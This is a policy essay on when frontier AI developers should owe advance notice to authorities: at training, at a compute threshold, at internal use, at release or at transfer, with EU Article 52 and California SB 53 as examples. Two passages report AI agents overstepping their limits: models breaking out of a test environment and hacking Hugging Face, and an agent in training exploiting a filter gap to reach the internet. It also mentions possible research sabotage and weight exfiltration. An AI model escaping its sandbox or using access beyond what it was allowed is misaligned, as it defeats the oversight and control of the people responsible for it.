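# When AI developers should have to give advance notice: at training, internal use, release or transfer

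## What an advance notice duty is and where in a model's life it can attach

An advance notice duty is a legal duty to tell an authority about an act before doing it, or by a fixed time close to it. Companies that plan a large merger owe such a notice to competition authorities, and employers that plan a mass layoff often owe one to their workers and to local officials. Over the past few years, lawmakers have begun to impose such duties on developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time (each law defines the category differently). Belfield (2025) points out in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that before then, a government would first hear of a powerful new model from the company's blog post.

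A law could require a developer to give notice when it buys chips, starts training a model, first uses the model internally, releases it, or transfers it to someone else. Most of the disagreement is about which of these steps should trigger the notice. That choice determines what an authority can learn from the notice and how much it can still do in response.

### The parts of a notice duty

The trigger is the event or measurement that makes a notice due. It can be an act, such as starting a training run, or a quantity. For AI, the quantity is usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which duties apply.

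An advance notice duty must also specify who receives the notice and what it contains. These choices depend on each other, since a developer can tell a security agency things it could not sensibly publish. Belfield suggests that before a training run, a developer could report the expected dates and compute, a description of the training data, the capability it expects and whether that comes near a risk threshold, where the computers are and who owns them, how it protects them, and who will test the model and for how long. This information would be useful partly because officials could cross-check it. Compute, data and duration should be roughly in proportion to one another and to the predicted capability, so a mismatch would give officials a reason to ask questions. For a model already in use inside a company, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock,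 Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the information to disclose into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

Lead time is the time between the notice and the act it announces. A waiting period is a time after notice during which the developer may not act. A law that sets a minimum lead time comes close to imposing a waiting period, but a law can also require notice as soon as a developer has firm plans and let it act the next day.

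The last part of the duty is the penalty for failing to give notice. A modest fine would do little to deter a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes heavier penalties. Authorities would halt training runs begun without notice, could sanction the developers and data centres at fault, and could make access to the newest chips conditional on compliance.

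### Licences, published reports and incident reports

A developer under a notice duty may proceed if it has filed and hears nothing back, while a developer under a licence must wait for approval. Belfield treats the two as ends of one path, on which companies first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually need approval, as a company does for a rocket launch. A licence can also apply at release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a late-2026 bill, as a full licensing regime because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

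The line between giving notice and needing a licence is less firm in practice than on paper. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out reading the scheme as authority for a mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which made them unavailable to the public. Later that month, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government and, at the government's request, launched it only to a small group. OpenAI released it broadly in July, after official approval. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, calls these events together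 a licence in all but name. That is an advocacy group's reading, and OpenAI did agree to the request. Still, the episode makes it hard to believe that a duty only to notify leaves a developer free to proceed when the recipient has other ways to punish it.

Published reports and incident reports differ from advance notice mainly in their timing. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year, according to the National Law Review. They must also report on the risks of their internal use of models every three months or on another reasonable schedule (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). A model could enter use and do damage between two such reports. Incident reports come after the event. SB 53 allows developers 15 days to report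 a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### A model's life on one timeline

An invented model with fixed dates makes the possible triggers easier to compare.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| −300 | The developer orders chips |
| 0 | Pretraining begins |
| 90 | Pretraining ends; post-training begins |
| 120 | Staff begin to use the model for research inside the company |
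| 210 | The developer releases the model |
| 400 | The developer transfers the model's weights to another company |

The intervals are plausible, though real ones vary a lot. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that pretraining takes weeks or months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found that frontier training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and that runs beyond roughly nine months make little economic sense. Its central estimate is that frontier runs will reach that limit in May 2027, so 90 days is fairly short for one of the largest runs. For comparison with the 90 days of internal use, Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months and that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026.

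On day −300 the model does not exist, so it cannot yet cause harm. The developer knows its budget and roughly how much compute the chips will deliver. It has committed a great deal of money, but it could still drop this model and use the chips to train something else or serve existing customers.

By day 0 the developer knows its inputs well. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once, so developers have to plan it in advance. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that the computing for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, excluding staff and other experiments and assuming a rental price they admit is optimistic. The developer can predict the model's capabilities much less reliably. Compute predicts loss, a measure of how badly a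 model predicts its data; lower loss tends to mean higher capability, and higher capability tends to mean more risk. All of these relationships are imprecise, and Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

During pretraining, a developer produces model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They are worth stealing because whoever holds them can run the model. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that this makes training harder to reverse than internal use or release. A company can stop using a model or withdraw it from customers, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. The company could delete them, but it seems unlikely to do so voluntarily just after paying for them.

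On day 90, the developer has paid for pretraining and has weights to guard, but it does not yet fully know what the model can do. Post-training covers the later stages, such as reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good outputs), that shape skills and behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that teaches it to write code or solve science problems. This gap has grown more important because, as Bengio and colleagues report, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can have as much effect as 5 to 20 times more training compute. METR thinks that AI agents could also begin to misbehave during training itself, so theft of the weights is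 no longer the only possible source of harm at this stage.

Internal deployment, the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, begins on day 120. The developer now has test results and gains experience with the model every day. The model may have access to code, training infrastructure and security controls. Delaney and colleagues list what could follow: sabotage of research, including the training of the next model; misuse by employees, some of whom work with versions that lack the usual safety filters; and an unauthorised copy of the weights leaving the company. Outsiders see almost nothing of internal deployment. Kwon and Casper, in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), observe that it lacks the public signals of trouble that a released product generates. Stix and colleagues, in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), suspect that companies test internal systems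 less systematically and so find faults only after something fails, though they call their account of internal practice speculative because outside information is lacking. By this point the company has spent most of the money for the model and has started to earn it back through the model's help with research, which gives the company a reason to resist any pause.

External release, on day 210, makes the model available to people outside the company, either as a service or as downloadable weights. By then the developer knows more about the model than it did at any earlier stage, and customers may be waiting. Release also allows strangers to misuse the model on a large scale. The developer can switch off a service but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

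The transfer on day 400 is a change of control, meaning that power over a developer, a model or its weights passes to someone else. Here the developer understands its model thoroughly and may understand the buyer rather poorly. Thieves with a copy of the weights could train away the safety measures, as Delaney and colleagues warn, and a lawful buyer acquires the same technical ability. (If the developer had already published the weights on day 210, the sale would add little.)

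In practice, these steps overlap and repeat, and a company may keep retraining a model that its staff already use. Kwon and Casper criticise existing rules for assuming that AI models, like most products, are developed and deployed at separate times. Any trigger that depends on a single date has the same problem.

### Gaming, leakage and usefulness

One test for comparing triggers is how easily a developer can game them, which means arranging an activity so that it falls outside the trigger without changing its substance. Suppose a law requires notice before public release. A developer that opens its model to forty chosen firms and calls this a research partnership has gamed the trigger if those firms use the model just as ordinary customers would.

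Leakage is risk that a trigger misses because the risk arises earlier, elsewhere or under an exception. It can occur without bad faith. Under the same law, an honest developer that files 30 days before release, on day 180, still gives no notice during the first 60 days of internal use.

A notice is useful if its recipient can act on the information while action still matters. That depends on the recipient as well as the date. In Belfield's examples, warning before training would let outside testers reserve staff for the week training ends, a national cyber agency help defend the computing cluster against spies, and job centres plan for retraining. These recipients need different facts at different times, so a notice that helps one may not help another.

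Leakage refers to dangers that a notice fails to cover. It is easy to confuse with disclosure risk, the chance that confidential information in a notice, such as planned release dates, costs or security arrangements, reaches competitors, thieves or the public. Broadening the duty can reduce leakage but increase disclosure risk, because it puts more secrets into government files.

Notice duties for AI developers are too new to have produced much evidence on these questions, so much of the evidence has to come from older law. Merger notification is comparable because its trigger depends largely on size, and the parties can try to structure a deal to stay below the threshold. Environmental review is comparable because officials must study a project's effects before they commit to it, so they must choose whether to examine the plan while it is vague or when it is nearly finished. Plant-closure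 law, which requires employers to announce large layoffs in advance, is close to a pure notice duty because the recipients can prepare for a layoff but cannot forbid it.

### Early notices and late ones

Choosing a date for notice involves a difficulty that David Collingridge described in 1980 for technology in general. Early on, society can still control a technology but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale in the 510 days between the order for chips and the release of the invented model. A notice on day −30 arrives while the authority can still influence the whole run, but it contains only plans and a forecast. A notice on day 180 can include real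 test results, but by then the developer has spent the money, used the model for two months and probably settled the launch plans.

A longer lead time does not solve this problem. If the law required notice 120 days before release, the notice would be due on day 90, before post-training, when the developer would know little more about the finished model's abilities than pretraining had shown.

How much control the developer keeps depends on the event, not just on how much time has passed. The developer can stop internal use on day 130 or close a public service on day 220, but it cannot take back weights that a thief copied on day 95 or that a buyer received on day 400. An authority that worries mostly about customers misusing a hosted service therefore loses less by waiting than one that worries mostly about theft, and the two could reasonably want their notices months apart.

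## The case for notice before training starts

An authority that worries about theft has the clearest reason to want a notice before training starts. At that point there are no weights to steal or misuse, and the developer can still choose a better-protected data centre, limit who has access to it and vet those people. Belfield notes that reaching the highest of the five security levels set out by RAND, a research organisation, would require tighter access to hardware and software and more staff vetting than AI companies are used to, and that they may need outside support. Because this work is slow, a notice that arrives with the first weights leaves no time to do it before the weights need protecting.

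The developer can also change the model more easily before training starts. Suppose the planned training data include a large collection of DNA and protein sequences, and a reviewer fears that the model will learn enough biology to help someone build a weapon. Before training, the developer can filter out the sequences. Afterwards, it must either train again or try to remove what the finished model learned, which is much harder to do reliably.

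These changes can still be expensive, but they cost less than changes made during a training run. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) assumes that renting one chip costs $1.80 an hour. At that price, leaving 100,000 chips idle while the developer improves its security costs about $4.3 million a day, though the developer can usually use the chips for something else. A developer that discovers a fault in its data on day 60 of a run faces the same idle time and also loses two months of training.

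### The American duty of 2023 to 2025

The United States briefly had a duty of this kind. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the government certain powers over industry, to make companies report "ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing, or producing" dual-use foundation models. This was the order's term for powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Companies also had to describe how they protected the training process. (A separate duty covered large computing clusters.)

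Until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed definition, the duty applied, in the wording Heim quotes, to "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Despite the past tense, the duty covered planned training runs, so it could work only if developers could calculate the total number of operations in advance. Heim thinks they can, because the model's design and the amount of data determine the number, and companies have good reason to budget carefully for something so expensive.

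In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a standing rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on runs above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. Companies would therefore have reported a run planned long in advance once or twice before it began, but one planned and launched between two reports only afterwards. One of the bureau's reasons was security. In a passage that Belfield quotes, it argued that hostile actors could disable or manipulate these models, and so "the U.S. Government needs information about the cybersecurity measures" that developers use.

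The public learned very little about what the government collected. The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used its powers to make developers report, and the bureau ran a pilot survey that year, but officials did not publish details of the training runs that companies had disclosed. There may have been little to disclose, since in April 2024 Heim knew of no model above 10^26 operations, although one seemed to exceed the lower threshold for biology. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had made its rule final. There is therefore a precedent for the wording of a pre-training notice, but hardly any evidence about whether officials could use one.

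### What the notice could contain

Belfield's list of contents for a notice builds on a promise sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to assess their models' risks "before and during training" where appropriate. The table below shows how five of the main items might look in a notice filed on day −30 by the developer of the previous section's invented model. The entries and the last column are illustrations.

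| Item | What the developer reports | How firm it is on day −30 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Pretraining from day 0 to day 90 | Fairly firm, though the start may slip |
| Expected compute | 3 × 10^26 FLOP, on 100,000 chips | Firm, within a modest margin |
| Data | 50 trillion tokens (fragments of words); no biological sequences; checks for data planted by attackers | Firm |
| Expected capability | Better at programming than the last model; may approach the company's own risk threshold for cyberattacks | A forecast, which could be badly wrong |
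| Monitoring plan | Tests every two weeks, and the results that would make the developer stop | Firm, because the developer chooses it |

An official could check some of these numbers against each other with simple arithmetic. If each chip sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, then 100,000 of them running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. A common rule of thumb gives a second estimate by multiplying the number of parameters (individual weights) by the number of tokens and then by six. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens, the result is also 3 × 10^26. If the developer had reported the same chips and dates but only 5 × 10^25 operations, about five-sixths of the machine time would be unaccounted for. The official would then know to ask whether the chips were serving customers for part of the day, or whether there was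 a second run that the developer had not mentioned.

The monitoring plan matters because the capability forecast is weak. Belfield accepts that nobody can perfectly predict a model's abilities from its inputs, and wants developers to explain how they will watch for surprises during the run. The plan also lets officials check, when the model is ready for release, whether the developer ran the tests and used the outside testers it promised. That is difficult if the developer first describes its testing after seeing the results.

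Belfield responds to the complaint about paperwork by arguing that companies already hold all this information. That seems right for dates, compute and location, which a company has to settle before it commits a data centre to one job for three months. It is less obviously right for the capability forecast, because a company may have several internal forecasts that disagree, and its lawyers will probably want to send the government the vaguest one.

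### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

The idea returned to American politics in November 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out five principles for legislation on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had long supported mandatory risk assessments for commercially released models, but the first principle goes further. According to the summary in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), developers would have to assess every frontier model when it starts training or internal use, because theft and misbehaviour are just as possible before a model's release as after it.

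A risk assessment due on the day training starts gives an authority no lead time. To turn it into advance notice, legislators would have to move the date forward by some weeks and name an authority to receive it. Another part of Amodei's plan practically requires them to. The government would be able to block a training run as well as a release, which Parekh calls something close to a licence to train, and an agency can hardly block a run that it hears about after the fact. (The plan also includes a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next one, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies.)

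OpenAI's leaders published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. The essay calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but Parekh points out that it gives the government no role and includes no means of enforcement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told a UN Security Council briefing that developers should defer training unless they can make an "extremely strong" case for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control*. A developer that took this standard seriously would have to write the case down before training began, so sending it to an authority would take little extra work.

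David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that big companies would use regulation to keep out small ones. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes a post in which Sacks described the requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Fixed costs can have this effect. A $5 million audit would be a negligible expense for a company with tens of billions in revenue but could put a start-up out of business.

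The reply is that the start-up would not be covered. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* describes the framework as applying only to companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) likewise covers models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks and uses revenue and spending thresholds to identify very large developers. Sacks had allowed for this answer in October, when a bill that Sacks attributed to Anthropic was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but that as written it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

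So the two sides disagree less about the principle than about where to set the threshold. The October draft set it at 10^25 FLOP. Sacks puts that about 100 times below the compute used to train the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Companies now seldom publish their training compute, so the factor of 100 is based on estimates. Still, the general worry is sound, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed threshold will cover smaller companies each year.

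Sacks was objecting to the whole package, though, and the objection is much weaker against notice alone. Heim points out that cost rises in proportion to compute, so if the computing for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, a run of 10^25 costs about $7 million. Preparing a notice would add less than 1% to the cost of the smaller run even at $50,000, a generous figure for a few pages of information that the company mostly has already. Audits and resident evaluators could cost many times more. A legislature persuaded by Sacks could reasonably exempt smaller developers from those requirements and still ask them for notice.

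### The training delays of 2026

The case for early notice depends on a developer being able to stop at the start of a run. Two of the largest developers did so in 2026. One was OpenAI, which paused some of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. When OpenAI announced the pause in August, its "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs" were still on hold, while smaller runs continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) adds that the planned runs included the biggest in the company's history, and that OpenAI first wanted to check that the resulting model would behave as expected.

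Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the improvements OpenAI made after July were not enough. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a machine can look up. The agent used the gap to reach the public internet, where it used a chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further.

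Anthropic's delay fits the argument best, because it came before the run and without an accident. The company postponed pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to protect its weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. A developer can still fix both easily before day 0. The delay is at least six weeks, which Amodei considers a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

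Developers can still stop a training run after it starts, as OpenAI did when it paused one in September. But by then the agent had already reached the internet. OpenAI later explained that its safety case, the structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, had assumed that the model could not get online and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. A reviewer who had read those two assumptions in a notice a month earlier could have asked somebody to attack the filter, though we don't know whether they would have found the gap.

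Both companies stopped voluntarily, so while the delays are good evidence that a willing developer can hold back a run, they are poor evidence that a notice would make a reluctant one do so. Developers can also become less willing. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control it, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The same article quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of a delayed release. A legal duty to give notice would make the government less dependent on companies' goodwill for such information. It would also cover a company's decision to go ahead after all, which companies have less reason to announce than a pause.

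### Weak forecasts, failed runs and unclear starts

The most serious problem with a pre-training notice is that it describes a model that doesn't exist yet. Compute is a crude guide to risk, and later training can add a great deal of capability that a forecast on day −30 may miss. An authority that judged a model's danger from the notice alone would often be wrong. It might delay a harmless model or, probably worse, decide that a dangerous one is safe.

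This objection is strong against using the notice as the basis for a licence, but weaker against using it to prepare. An official can find out whether the data centre is secure, or schedule outside testers, without an accurate forecast of what the model will be able to do. A rough forecast is enough to decide which runs deserve the most attention.

Some runs also fail because the model learns badly, the hardware breaks down or the company changes its plans. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, since companies rarely publicise the runs they abandon. An authority would therefore receive some notices about models that never appear. Each takes little time to handle, but an office with six staff could waste a good part of its year on them. A failed run can still matter, because if the developer abandons it on day 70, the partly trained weights still exist and may be worth stealing.

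It can be hard to say when training starts, because developers often train an existing model further instead of beginning from nothing. The big runs that OpenAI held back in August 2026 were for reinforcement learning, which usually comes after pretraining. A law that required notice only before pretraining could have missed them, even though they were the runs that worried OpenAI. Of the delays described above, only Anthropic's clearly concerned the start of pretraining.

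A broader definition could require notice before any run that will use more than a set amount of compute, whatever model it starts from. If the amount were 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer could add 12 × 10^25 to an old model in three runs of 4 × 10^25 and never file. The law could prevent this by adding up all the training since the last notice, so that the second run would trigger a new one. It would then need a rule about whose training counts. If a small company adapts a large developer's model and the law counts the original training as well, the small company would have to file a notice for a few days' work on a few hundred chips, and Sacks would be right about custom models. Counting only the compute that the small company adds would avoid this.

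Supporters of early notice can answer much of this by proposing a short first notice with required updates. The developer would file its dates, compute, data and plans, giving ranges where it is unsure. It would send an update if, for example, the expected compute rose by half, the start date moved by more than a month, a test during training gave a result well above the forecast, or the run ended early. Anthropic could have reported its postponement in one line. The quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would also have provided regular updates, but a surprise in the first week of a quarter could have gone unreported for nearly three months.

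A developer that knows it can update its forecast later has less reason to be frank at first. It could file a bland forecast on day −30 and a more alarming one on day 85. The rule would have to make it a violation to file a forecast the developer did not believe, which is difficult to prove without access to the company's internal documents. Updates also can't restore the advantages of early notice. If the developer reports on day 60 that the model is unexpectedly good at breaking into computers, that is very useful to the people who will test it, but the weights are already in the data centre the developer chose two months earlier.

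## The case for notice when a compute threshold is crossed

Any duty to report training runs needs a way to separate the few large runs from the thousands of small ones by students, start-ups and research groups. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute for this. They can also use it to set the timing, requiring notice when a model's total compute passes a set figure, whatever stage its training has reached.

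### Why lawmakers chose compute

Compute is an attractive trigger for notice because people can work it out at every stage. Before training, the developer can estimate it from the chips and dates, or from the size of the model and its data, as in the previous section's two calculations. During training, the developer can keep a running total. Afterwards, a cloud company that rented out the chips can check the figure, because it knows how many it supplied and for how long. Heim and Koessler point out that it can do this without revealing the developer's trade secrets. Capability tests and user counts are closer to what an authority cares about, but they are available too late to trigger early notice, since the tests require a model and there are no users to count until release.

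Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold is hard to game. A developer can stay below it by using less compute, but the resulting model will generally be less capable and so less risky. This is a good argument as long as training methods stay the same. They accept that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, but in 2024 they thought this might happen gradually.

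*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, adds that a high enough threshold leaves out universities, hobbyists and small companies without a separate exemption for each, because training near the frontier costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialised chips.

Both works treat the threshold only as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The institute's article gives an example of why compute can't do much more. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost every arithmetic question wrong, until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Nobody could have predicted the jump from the compute figure, though some researchers think such jumps partly reflect how the tests are scored. A notice duty suits a measure this rough, because if the model turns out to be harmless, the developer has lost only the time spent writing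 the notice.

### Article 52 and its two-week clock

The European Union's AI Act imposes a duty of this kind. The Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 then requires the company behind the model (the "provider") to notify the European Commission.

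The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must include the information that demonstrates this. The provider can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. If the Commission learns of a model that nobody reported, it can designate the model itself. It must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 52 doesn't require the provider to stop training while the Commission reads the notice.

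A hurried reader might think that a developer has two weeks from the moment its running total passes 10^25. Some arithmetic shows how late that could be. Suppose a developer uses 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second

A day has 86,400 seconds, so the chips perform about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day. The total passes 10^25 FLOP on day 6 and 10^26 on day 58, and reaches about 1.6 × 10^26 after 90 days. The table shows when a notice would be due if the developer had approved the run on day −60.

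| | 10^25 threshold | 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Running total passes the threshold | Day 6 | Day 58 |
| Latest notice if the clock starts at the crossing | Day 20 | Day 72 |
| Latest notice if the clock starts when the developer knows it will cross | Day −46 | Day −46 |

If the threshold were 10^26 and the notice period began only at the crossing, an authority might not hear of a 90-day run until four-fifths of it was over. Article 52 prevents this by also starting the period when a developer knows it will cross the threshold. A developer that reserves 50,000 chips for three months knows it will pass 10^25, because it would have to abandon the run within a week to stay below. So although Article 52 refers to a threshold, it in effect requires developers to give notice of any large run at the planning stage.

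A recital in the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory passages before its articles, notes that developers plan training and allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends that they will pass the threshold. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also expect providers to estimate the total before the main pretraining run begins. Providers may choose their own estimation method if they believe it is accurate to within 30%.

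That margin matters only near the threshold. A developer that honestly expects to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP could end up using 1.04 × 10^25, and might realize this only a few days beforehand. A developer planning to use ten times as much can't plausibly claim that crossing the threshold surprised it. It could still dispute when it "knew", since engineers may settle on a design weeks before the board approves the budget. Legislators could reduce this uncertainty by counting the notice deadline from an event that leaves a record, such as reserving the chips.

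### How many models will pass each threshold

The argument that a threshold selects few developers weakens as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that training models for release would use 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among large and small models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

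| Threshold | Public models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These aren't forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate. Some models will never be available in Europe, which would make the EU's number smaller. But the historical data cover only notable models and leave out most adaptations by other companies, so the true count could be higher. The forecasts also exclude models that developers keep for internal use.

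The forecast number of notices looks manageable. An increase from 30 models to 165 in 44 months averages about three new models a month, and a small office could read three short notices a month. Supervising 165 models closely would be much harder, so the forecast is more of a problem for the Act's other obligations than for Article 52. Kumar and Manning, however, expect more new models each year than the year before. Epoch AI similarly concluded from its own projections that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

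### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Raising the threshold looks much less attractive since Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some had used far less, and the group included models that had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, McCandlish accepted that publishing this would put Anthropic at some disadvantage to its competitors but thought the matter had become too important to keep secret.

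Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the same day that better algorithms have produced most of the recent growth in capability, so the size of a single run has become a poor guide to how good the model is. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press, reports Kaplan's view that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever training a model on more than 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow itself down.

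Because the word "most" allows exceptions, Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26, as Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). But backslashN also reports that Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes post-training. If so, a law can't bring models that are below the threshold above it simply by counting reinforcement learning as well.

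California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Its effect depends on whether a duty applies to a company or to a model. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above the threshold, so Anthropic could well be covered because of its largest model. But its duty to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model would not extend to a model below the threshold, even one among the best in the world. An advance notice duty triggered by 10^26 would have the same gap, because it would also apply to each model separately, and it would have missed most of what Anthropic released in 2026. A competitor with equally good methods but no model above the threshold could escape such a law altogether.

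As a second example, McCandlish argued that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face hack outside the rules. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack, whereas Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable in the EU. This contrast fits McCandlish's argument, but the threshold may not be the whole explanation. SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly, counting a developer's loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so a lower threshold alone might not have made the hack reportable.

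Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. That is some evidence of good faith, although Anthropic can afford the paperwork more easily than almost any other developer.

The disclosure also weakens Sacks's objection that 10^25 FLOP is about 100 times below the compute of the leading models, because the gap is less than tenfold for most of the 2026 Claude models. Sacks is still right that a fixed threshold reaches smaller companies over time, but it also misses more capable models, and raising the threshold to fix the first problem would worsen the second. The institute's article cites research that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that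 takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 might keep it from missing such models only until the middle of 2029, or for less time if progress is now faster.

### Splitting, distillation and heavier post-training

Any law that sets a compute threshold has to define which operations count towards it. According to the institute's article, there is no agreed standard. Most published estimates include only the final pretraining run, but Recital 111 of the EU Act covers all the work meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning (further training on more specific data) and the production of synthetic data (training material generated by a model).

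The broad definition is better at preventing a developer from splitting a run. Suppose a developer trains two specialist models with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each and then combines them into one. Neither run reaches 10^26, but 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP went into the finished model. Cumulative counting would catch this, but a rule about the final run would miss it. Even an honest developer may find it hard to identify a final run. Nesov infers from the companies' published data that OpenAI and Anthropic probably continue pretraining existing models and release versions along the way.

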